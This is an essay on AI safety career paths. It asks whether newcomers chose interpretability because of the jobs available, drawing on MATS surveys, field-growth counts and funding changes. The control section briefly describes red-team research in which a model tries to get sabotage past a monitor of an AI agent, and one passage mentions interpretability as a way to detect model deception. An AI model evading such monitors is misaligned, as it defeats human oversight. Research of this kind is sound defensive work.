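Funders of independent researchers said they had plenty of talented applicants, but wanted more proposals in a few established directions and fewer new agendas. That preference probably helped people in interpretability, which had public lists of problems and software for working on them. But the study doesn't break down demand by agenda, so it can't show that interpretability employers wanted more people than employers in other agendas did.

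One reader of the study compared asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. People with new ideas may be most useful when they start organisations, and a survey can't reach organisations that don't exist yet. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected that managers were the team's most important vacancy and that the study undervalued research engineers. The MATS author replied that one manager makes room for five to ten more researchers, so a training programme should still produce more Iterators than managers. About 18 months after the study, MATS's Ryan Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety that finding more Amplifiers was still the easiest way to help the field grow.

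For the second study, which MATS published in 2026, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. They worked at laboratories, non-profits, companies, think tanks and government bodies. Most of the interviews were about technical research. MATS describes the results as impressions, not statistics.

The main finding was that organisations had too few senior people to supervise the juniors who wanted to join. A senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, so an organisation with money for another beginner may have nobody to teach them, and it then hires someone who needs little supervision. Because a bad hire would take up even more of the senior staff's time, employers rely heavily on recommendations from researchers they trust. They give less weight to publications and interviews, and very little to ordinary academic references,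 because professors tend to praise all their students. A few large organisations had enough supervisors but no permission to add staff.

A mentored programme can provide the recommendation, but some employers told Teichman that three months is too short. A researcher may do well under close supervision and still be unable to choose a good project alone. Other employers suggested four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people, although the candidates would finish less research.

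Programmes were also training many people relative to the number of new posts. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* put MATS's intake at more than 100 aspiring researchers a year. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that technical staff grew by 21 per cent a year, which implies about 105 additional posts across all agendas in the latest year. MATS alone could have filled nearly all of them. Some posts also open because people leave, and some trainees start doctorates or their own organisations, but several other programmes were training people too.

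The employers Teichman interviewed expected AI to make entry harder still. Experienced engineers can tell when a model has written poor code, but juniors often accept it. Organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to run experiments. Most of the technical organisations also expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, once AI systems did more of the routine experimental work. MATS hadn't formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up, so these forecasts are probably a poor basis for a student's choice of subject.

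### Evaluations, scalable oversight and control

Job growth was clearest in evaluations. In 2023, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* reported 13 people at ARC Evals, which became METR, and about 50 elsewhere. By September 2025, METR, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had about 100 people between them, not counting evaluators at universities and frontier laboratories. All three started or took their present form in 2023. The British government funds the institute, while METR and Apollo have relied largely on philanthropy.

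Evaluators need to write software and run experiments on language models, but they don't need to know how to analyze a network's internals. MATS's 2026 study gives experience with language-model evaluations as an example of what could get an outside candidate considered for a safety research job at a laboratory. But for jobs putting safety methods into products, the laboratories preferred their own engineers, who already knew the company's systems.

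The main employers in scalable oversight were large organizations. Google DeepMind had an "amplified oversight" team, Jan Leike led a scalable alignment team at Anthropic, and the UK AI Security Institute had researchers working on debate. These employers funded most of the work themselves, although the Long-Term Future Fund supported some of it. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* found no named successor to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company had dissolved in 2024. The number of posts almost certainly grew between 2021 and early 2024. It is unclear whether it has grown since, because nobody counts these teams separately from the rest of the laboratories' safety staff.

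A newcomer had fewer small employers to try than in interpretability. According to the 2024 interviews, the laboratories also required very strong software engineering skills for nearly all their safety jobs, because a weak programmer can easily get lost in a company's huge codebase. A doctoral student could still study debate or weak supervisors at a university, using publicly available models.

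Control was the newest of these agendas and grew from almost nothing. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* reports that the turn towards control noted the year before had continued. Redwood, which had recruited newcomers to interpretability in 2022, had become a control organisation by the 2025 count. That count lists only 11 people working on control, but the 2025 review estimates 5 to 50 because it includes staff at the UK AI Security Institute and all three frontier laboratories. Those employers fund their own teams, while Redwood depends on donors.

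The work suits people who like building a system and then trying to break it. A researcher might design a monitor for an AI agent's actions and have another model try to get sabotage past it. She would need to be a good programmer, but could begin with public models. The MATS author who replied to Anthropic's interpretability researcher guessed that scholars who had worked on control, evaluations or scalable oversight could become strong research engineers. Someone who chose one of these agendas first might have moved into interpretability later, since Anthropic's interpretability team was looking for such engineers.

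### Agent foundations after MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, was the largest employer in agent foundations. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists it with ten technical staff and marks its technical side as closed in 2024. From that year, the analysis lists MIRI as a non-technical organisation, with five people working on advocacy. Anyone who had hoped to do mathematical research there had to look elsewhere.

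There were few other places to look for a job. Dovetail, CORAL and Orthogonal had eight people between them in 2025, and MIRI had accounted for the other ten of the 18 posts in the count. The count uses ten as a rough estimate for every year, so MIRI may have had more or fewer researchers when it stopped. By that estimate, the three remaining groups would have had to more than double in size to replace it.

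Dovetail may have grown a little. Its founder, Alex Altair, put its average full-time staff at two in 2024, and the 2025 count was five. Some money was also available for established researchers. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, a related attempt to build a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, had about three people and support from Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and two British government bodies. Abram Demski, formerly of MIRI, was still publishing on how an AI system could modify itself without changing its goals. But funders who would support Kosoy or Demski might not support a graduate with no record in the subject.

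Theoretical research was hard to enter even before MIRI's change. 80,000 Hours warned that it had fewer jobs than experimental research, especially for people who wanted to contribute to someone else's project. It thought most such jobs were probably at universities, for instance as doctoral positions. Applicants needed to be strong in mathematics, and many would spend their time proving theorems or developing formal frameworks.

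They also had trouble proving themselves quickly. An interpretability applicant could send Nanda the results of a 12-hour project. To assess Connectors, the 2024 interviewees mostly recommended conversations with several experts, usually over some weeks, and few experts had time for that. MATS had set out to train more alignment theorists, but after those interviews it decided to favour Iterators, who were easier to identify, train and place in jobs. Agent foundations therefore lost some of its support for beginners around the time it lost its main employer.

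### More posts did not always mean better odds

A newcomer's chance of getting a job depends on the number of applicants as well as the number of posts. None of these counts includes applicants, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose that in one year interpretability has 40 posts and 800 applicants, while agent foundations has 8 posts and 80 applicants. Each person applies in only one field, and employers fill every post:

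- Interpretability: 40 ÷ 800 = 5 per cent.
- Agent foundations: 8 ÷ 80 = 10 per cent.

Interpretability has five times as many posts, but an average applicant has half the chance of getting one.

An applicant's chances also depend on experience. Suppose also that employers will give beginners only 10 of the 40 interpretability posts, and that 600 of the 800 applicants are beginners. A beginner then has a 10 in 600 chance, or about 1.7 per cent, while the 200 experienced applicants compete for 30 posts and have a 15 per cent chance. Adding more senior posts would raise the field's overall success rate without helping beginners. Adding a few mentors could help them more in the short run, if MATS is right that employers are short of supervisors.

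The real odds in agent foundations may well have been worse than in this example. MATS reported in 2024 that many aspiring Connectors were applying to training programmes, although hardly any employers wanted to hire them. But interpretability's courses, free software and public appeals for researchers must have attracted more applicants to that field too. Without application figures from employers, nobody can say which field was easier to enter.

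Interpretability had a more definite advantage in its larger number of employers. The 2025 count has ten interpretability organisations, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI also hired for the subject. Someone who lost a job at one could apply to several others, whereas a researcher leaving MIRI had three small groups to choose from. A person who expected to need a second job within five years might therefore prefer a 5 per cent chance of a first job in interpretability to a 10 per cent chance of one in agent foundations.

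## Did newcomers follow the jobs?

Interpretability had more employers than control or agent foundations, so a newcomer who mainly wanted a job in AI safety had good reason to choose it. It is hard to tell how many people chose it for that reason. MATS and others have recorded what newcomers worked on and where some went afterwards, but have published very little about why they chose interpretability over other agendas.

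If newcomers were following jobs, interest in interpretability should have risen after companies began advertising jobs in the field and fallen when those openings disappeared. It should also have been stronger among people who needed a salary soon than among, say, doctoral students with three years of funding left. Both tests require comparing interpretability with other AI safety agendas, because ChatGPT's release in November 2022 probably increased interest in all kinds of AI safety work.

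### Applications and places at MATS

Most of the evidence comes from the mentoring programme MATS. MATS reports that in summer 2023 about a fifth of its scholars' final projects involved mechanistic interpretability, and a third involved evaluations or demonstrations of what models could do. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that 37 per cent of the next cohort's talks featured mechanistic interpretability, and 52 per cent featured interpretability of any kind.

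| Cohort | Applicants | Places | Interpretability's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Not given | Not given | About a fifth of projects (mechanistic only) |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 | 44% of scholars' research; 37% of talks (mechanistic only) |
| Summer 2024 | Not given | Not given | 35% of scholars' research (planned) |
| Winter 2025 | Not given | About 80 | Deliberately reduced; no figure |
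| Summer 2025 | Not given | 98 | No figure |
| Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 offers | Not counted separately |

The timing of the rise between the first two cohorts roughly fits the claim that newcomers followed the jobs. OpenAI announced Superalignment in July 2023, and Anthropic advertised for interpretability researchers at around the same time. But Anthropic also published its first large set of sparse autoencoder features that October, which could have attracted people who never looked at job adverts.

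The way MATS fills its places makes the rise even harder to interpret. Its staff choose the mentors and decide how many scholars each may take before the mentors pick from the applicants. Neel Nanda took ten of the 63 scholars that winter, or 16 per cent of the cohort. If MATS had given five of his places to mentors in other agendas, interpretability's share would have fallen by eight percentage points, even with no change in what newcomers wanted to work on.

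The final list of projects also leaves out the applicants whom mentors turned away. Rocket and colleagues report that some mentors accepted a third of their applicants and others as few as 2.6 per cent, so an agenda could attract many applicants and still account for very few projects. Some applicants may also have chosen their mentor strategically. Someone who preferred agent foundations might have applied to Nanda because he had more places, and she would then appear in the list as an interpretability researcher. In that case a paid opening would have changed her topic, although it offered a ten-week stipend and not a job.

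From 2024, interpretability's share of places reflects MATS's policy even more than before. Staff thought mechanistic interpretability had taken up too much of the winter cohort and planned to admit more people for evaluations, scalable oversight and control. They planned to cut interpretability from 44 to 35 per cent of scholars' research in summer 2024, although it still attracted more interest than any other subject from both applicants and prospective mentors. MATS also reduced interpretability's share in winter 2025, when the programme had about 80 scholars. MATS's *Summer 2025* gives the size of the next cohort, 98, but no breakdown by agenda.

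MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 2,203 applicants for summer 2026, five times as many as in winter 2023–24. Applicants could tick several broad tracks, but there was no interpretability track. The empirical track, which includes most interpretability work, attracted 1,683 people. Theory attracted 687, nearly a third of all applicants, even though there were very few jobs in it. This is only mild evidence against the claim that newcomers followed the jobs, because ticking an extra box takes almost no effort.

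### What newcomers said about money and careers

MATS scholars seem to have cared less about the stipend than one might expect. Before the winter 2023–24 programme, alumni told MATS the lowest stipend they would have accepted. The average was $2,160 a month, less than half the $4,800 that scholars received that winter, and 35 per cent would have come without a stipend. Some had savings or a job to return to, and MATS provided housing and food. One former scholar said that the stipend mattered mostly as a sign that the programme was serious.

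Rocket and colleagues acknowledge that these people were answering with hindsight, and that anyone for whom the stipend was too low would never have become an alumnus. They had heard of one person who decided not to apply for that reason. We also can't learn much from the answers about whether later jobs attracted people, since someone may work unpaid for ten weeks because she expects a well-paid job afterwards.

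MATS scholars wanted to work at the frontier labs. When MATS asked them which organisations they would like to see at its careers fair, the three most popular were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. This surprised a reader who worked in AI policy and thought most scholars could do more good elsewhere. MATS replied that most of the cohort worked on interpretability, oversight or control, and that some of the world's leading teams in those subjects were at the labs. It added that scholars generally liked the idea of working for an evaluations organisation or a government institute, but preferred to continue their existing research.

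The reader suspected that people wanted lab jobs because they liked the labs' research, but also that they chose that research because they wanted the jobs. MATS accepted that money and status might motivate some scholars. Neither the reader nor MATS had evidence of which preference usually came first.

MATS asked mentors to rate how committed each scholar was to reducing the risks from AI. A score of 5 out of 10 described someone who might switch to other work if safety research became too inconvenient. Mentors gave 85 per cent of scholars at least a 6. Among scholars who scored 5 or less, 63 per cent had a mentor at a frontier laboratory, compared with 27 per cent of higher-rated scholars.

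One would expect this if the laboratories attracted people who cared more about their careers, but only eight or nine scholars can have scored that low. MATS thought laboratory mentors probably judged more strictly and probably also had more of the less committed scholars. A critic found the second explanation much more likely, and questioned whether mentors who had taken laboratory jobs could judge this kind of commitment. The ratings cover every agenda, so they don't show whether interpretability scholars were unusual.

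MATS also asked the winter scholars what they would most likely have done without the programme. More than a third said they would have done alignment research anyway, about 24 per cent alone and 13 per cent with a mentor. Another 21 per cent would have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment, and 13 per cent would have taken classes. These answers help to show how many people the programme brought into alignment, but not how many it moved from one research agenda to another.

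There is even less evidence about people who needed money soon. Almost half of the winter scholars were students, but Rocket and colleagues don't compare students' choice of agenda with others'. One former scholar in a later survey found short-term grants too stressful and spent years applying for "any AI safety positions that work with my constraints". This person seems to have cared much more about getting a job than about the subject, as the jobs claim predicts, but there is no way to tell how common that was.

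### Where alumni went

By July 2025, according to Wiblin, Nanda had mentored 50 junior researchers, and seven of them (14 per cent) were working at major AI companies. Wiblin doesn't say how many of the seven still worked on interpretability. Some of the other 43 had only recently finished, and others may have preferred a doctorate, a non-profit or a start-up such as Goodfire. But anyone who joined Nanda's stream expecting a job at a frontier laboratory was taking a considerable risk, even though Nanda himself was hiring.

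In the same interview, Nanda described hiring Josh Engels, who was partway through a doctorate in interpretability. Nanda was already convinced that Engels was excellent and persuaded him to leave the doctorate several years early. Engels had therefore chosen the field before Nanda offered him a job. Anthropic also asked for some previous work on interpretability in its advertisements for scientists, so many successful applicants must have chosen the field before they had a job offer.

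In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts and received 72 replies. Of the respondents, 49 per cent had jobs or internships in alignment or control, and 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. Slightly more than half had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64 per cent of those who gave details had accepted an offer. Many alumni seem to have stayed in alignment as independent researchers without a job, though some of them were probably still looking for one.

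The 72 respondents were 46 per cent of those alumni, so there were about 157 in all. Of the respondents, 78 per cent still worked on alignment, but the share for the whole group could be anywhere from about 36 per cent, if no non-respondents did, to about 90 per cent, if all of them did. More recently, in an advertisement for its summer 2026 programme, MATS claimed that 80 per cent of alumni from before 2025 worked directly in AI safety or security. That is close to the earlier 78 per cent, but MATS was recruiting when it published the newer figure, and neither figure counts interpretability researchers separately.

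In the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them, and 123 responded. MATS reports that 32 mentioned better skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Many evidently valued help with getting a job, but this doesn't show that they chose their subject with a job in mind, since someone who picks a topic out of curiosity may be just as glad of a good reference.

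### Four changes in the job market

Surveys are a poor guide to motives. A better test is what newcomers did when money or jobs suddenly disappeared, which has happened at least four times.

The largest funding shock was the collapse of FTX in November 2022. The Long-Term Future Fund received more applications a month in early 2023 than it had in 2022, whereas we would expect fewer people to seek careers in the field if grants had been the main attraction. But the increase doesn't show that newcomers were indifferent to money, because people who had lost funding from FTX's Future Fund were looking for a replacement, and ChatGPT came out in the same month as the collapse. FTX had also paid for many kinds of safety research, so its collapse made an alignment career riskier in general without making interpretability much less attractive than the alternatives.

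The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team in May 2024 is a slightly better test, because it removed a particular employer. But it affected only about 25 people, and scalable oversight lost at least as much as interpretability. Within a month, Anthropic was looking for seven more people for its interpretability team, so a newcomer who watched the job market closely could reasonably have thought her prospects were no worse. MATS was also cutting interpretability's share of its places at the time, so a fall in the number of interpretability scholars wouldn't show that fewer people wanted to work on it.

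Apollo's interpretability researchers left in 2025, but several continued the same work at Goodfire. Because the jobs had moved there, someone following the jobs would have applied to Goodfire and stayed in interpretability, and so would someone who simply liked the subject.

Google DeepMind's change of direction was different because the jobs remained but the work changed. People who wanted a job there would presumably have turned to probes, monitoring and other practical methods, while people who loved reverse-engineering would have looked for another mentor. Nanda's stream continued to attract people, and MATS now says he has worked with about 60 scholars.

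The scholars' projects don't reliably show their motives, because Nanda has a large say in what they work on. A newcomer might also have changed direction because his argument convinced her, and her choice would be the same as that of someone who only wanted the job.

MATS was well placed to find out whether newcomers followed the jobs. The deadline for its summer 2026 programme was 18 January, seven weeks after Nanda's team published its case for pragmatic interpretability. If MATS had asked applicants whether they preferred ambitious or pragmatic work, it could have compared their answers with those of earlier applicants. But it had no interpretability track, and MATS (2026) leaves Nanda out of its comparisons between mentors because he runs his own selection process. MATS could ask future applicants to rank the agendas before they see the list of mentors, then record which mentors they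 apply to. If many applicants switched to the agenda with the most places, that would be good evidence that openings affect choices.

### Other reasons to choose interpretability

Interpretability would probably have attracted many newcomers even if nobody had been hiring, partly because a beginner can try it without much preparation and quickly find out whether she likes it. In winter 2023–24, Nanda asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem and show him what they had found. David Dalrymple, a mentor who works on provably safe AI, asked his applicants for their favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a mathematical model that combines chance, continuous change and sudden switches. A programmer could attempt Nanda's task over a weekend but might need months of reading before she could give Dalrymple a sensible answer.

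Quick experiments better explain why newcomers chose interpretability over theory than why they chose it over evaluations, because anyone with access to a language model can test its behaviour in an afternoon. In summer 2023, more MATS projects were on evaluations and demonstrations than on mechanistic interpretability, and scholars who wanted fast results may have split between the two.

Interpretability had an advantage in its teaching material, though good teaching can get people to try a subject more easily than it can get them to spend years on it. People could learn from ARENA's exercises, Nanda's software and his list of open problems, and they could watch him do research. One of his unedited three-hour videos about a famous paper has 30,000 views, far more than the number of people with interpretability jobs. In winter 2023–24, 14 people joined his month of online training as auditors,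 knowing they couldn't go on to the funded research phase, so something else must have interested them. Still, as far as MATS knows, none of them finished the research project at the end of the month.

The training also let people find out whether they wanted to continue. Jay Bailey, who took part in winter 2022–23 and wasn't selected for the research phase, said it had helped him decide whether to pursue interpretability in the long term. A research agenda without such a course depends on people willing to commit with much less information.

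Newcomers may also have been following mentors. In the 2024 alumni survey, 72 per cent of respondents said mentorship was either the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value. A graduate who wants to learn research, without a strong preference among agendas, could sensibly apply to the person most likely to teach her well. If many of the available mentors study interpretability, she will probably study it too. This explanation fits the MATS figures at least as well as the jobs claim does, because the number of scholars in each agenda depended heavily on who was mentoring.

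Some people joined because the subject interested them. Language models do remarkable things, and a physicist or biologist may want to know how, whatever the salary. Several of the people who built the field, including Chris Olah, worked on it before it offered an obvious career.

Belief that the work matters is probably the hardest motive to separate from the others. In the alumni survey, one respondent hoped to use interpretability to check whether a model's internal reasoning matched its outward behaviour, which could help reveal deception. Someone who believed in this work might accept an insecure grant or work without pay. But newcomers form such beliefs partly by watching experts and employers. When Anthropic described interpretability as one of its core bets on safety, a student could have taken this as evidence both that the research was important and that the company was hiring,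 and she might not have known which influenced her more.

### Skills for ordinary machine-learning jobs

Some people in AI safety suspect that newcomers choose interpretability because it prepares them for jobs outside the field. Interpretability researchers spend much of their time writing code that runs language models, managing experiments on GPUs and preparing papers for machine-learning conferences. Employers who have never heard of alignment can see the value of that experience. A graduate who spent a year proving theorems about idealised agents would have much more trouble explaining that work to a recruiter.

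The most plausible version of the jobs claim is that newcomers could fall back on other machine-learning work. There are only a few hundred interpretability jobs, but machine-learning engineers can work in almost any industry. A newcomer could accept poor odds of a job at Anthropic because her second choice was also attractive. This would also explain why losing a few interpretability jobs had no obvious effect on interest in the subject, since the other jobs would still have been available.

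However, the same argument applies to evaluations and control, which also involve a lot of programming with language models. It gives newcomers a reason to avoid pure theory, but little reason to prefer interpretability to other experimental work. An ordinary job may also prepare people better for similar jobs than interpretability research does. One MATS alumnus thought he would plausibly have improved more as an engineer in his previous job, where the technical problems were harder. The fifth of winter scholars who would otherwise have been at a technology company hardly needed interpretability to get a job at one.

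The causation could also run the other way. People who already enjoy machine-learning engineering may be drawn to the alignment agenda that most resembles it. They would have had the same fallback whatever they chose.

Only one of the 72 alumni in the 2024 survey worked on making AI systems more capable, and MATS later learned of two more. Two of those three were involved in pretraining, the first large stage of training a model, at Anthropic. The low number is evidence against the idea that many newcomers used alignment research as a stepping stone, but alumni who had left alignment may have been less likely to answer. Having other jobs to fall back on can also influence someone's choice to enter the field, even if they never take one.

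Companies might also support interpretability internships partly because the interns could later move to commercial work. Others who know the laboratories doubt that Google DeepMind hires interpretability researchers for this reason, and its job advertisements describe safety work.

### The charge that newcomers avoid the hard problems

Some critics worry that the same qualities that make interpretability a good subject for beginners lead newcomers to choose problems that offer quick results over problems that would decide whether advanced AI is safe. This is known as the streetlight effect, after the joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. On this view, studying the features of today's language models may do little to help researchers understand a future system that invents concepts no human has ever had.

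A reader raised a milder form of this complaint after MATS published its summer 2023 figures. He thought the large number of projects in evaluations and mechanistic interpretability might mean the programme favoured work with clear feedback over more speculative and neglected agendas. MATS disagreed, saying it was mainly a programme for prosaic alignment (research on AI systems built with roughly today's methods), so the mix of projects did not show that it had lost sight of its purpose.

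That answers the complaint about MATS better than the complaint about the field, since someone still has to do the speculative work. A better reply is that researchers often can't tell in advance which problem is important, and an odd result from a simple experiment may lead them to it. Another is that interpretability has difficult questions of its own, such as whether two models that behave alike represent the world in the same way. A newcomer who starts with a small circuit can move on to these questions once she knows how to do research.

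One MATS alumnus planned to start with interpretability, the more tractable problem, because he thought the important ones depended on it. He wanted to find out how to break neural networks into parts so that interpretability could "get started properly". He hoped that good interpretability would make good work on agent foundations possible, and that this would in turn make good work on alignment possible.

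Critics reply that people have long promised to get to the hard problems later. They would rather fund talented newcomers who want to work on those problems directly, even if that leaves less money for established agendas. The disagreement is partly about whether today's experiments can lead to progress on the difficulties of aligning a much more intelligent system. If they can, interpretability is a sensible place to start, but otherwise years of good experiments might bring no progress on the main problem.

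Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, thinks the turn to pragmatic interpretability has left room for long projects by people who want to understand everything. He explained why in early 2026 on The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. AI systems may eventually do decades of research in a short time, and he thought the groundwork people lay now would make it easier to hand such projects over to them. His argument depends on those systems being trustworthy enough to do the work.

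Newcomers' preference for tractable problems makes it harder to test whether they followed the jobs. Funders and employers also favor research that produces visible progress, because they have to decide whom to pay. A newcomer who chooses an easy first problem will therefore tend to end up in a research area with jobs, even if she has never considered them.

### How jobs attracted people indirectly

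A job opening affects a newcomer directly if she sees it and decides to study interpretability. Jobs can also affect people who never look for one. A company pays a researcher, who publishes and takes on students, and the students choose interpretability because someone was willing to teach them. Nanda's scholars may have been attracted by his videos or reputation, but Google DeepMind was paying his salary while he supervised most of them.

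Employers lose some research time when their staff mentor. In winter 2023–24, 74 per cent of the mentors who answered MATS's survey said that mentoring took time from projects they would otherwise have worked on. Employers could have stopped much of this teaching by insisting that researchers work only on the employer's priorities. But employers may also benefit, because a mentor can observe a scholar for up to six and a half months before deciding whether to hire her.

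Grants had similar effects. Jessica Rumbelow and Jesse Hoogland, both former MATS scholars, received money to start their own research groups and then returned as mentors in winter 2023–24. David Lindner and Jérémy Scheurer also mentored that winter, about a year after receiving a small grant to attend Redwood's interpretability programme. Another MATS alumnus told the programme that Apollo Research would not exist without it. Apollo then employed people in both interpretability and evaluations, so stipends didn't always benefit just one research agenda.

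These indirect effects could be larger than the direct ones. Nanda holds one job at Google DeepMind but has worked with about 60 scholars. The effects can also outlast the job, because his software and recorded lessons would still be available if he left. But he also mentored people while living on a grant, and he would probably have kept teaching if DeepMind had never hired him. The job's contribution is how many more people he taught there than he could have otherwise, which nobody knows.

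Indirect effects also take time to appear. If Google DeepMind had closed Nanda's team at the end of 2023, newcomers would have lost only a few possible jobs. But ten places in that winter's MATS cohort might have gone to other mentors, perhaps ones with different research agendas.
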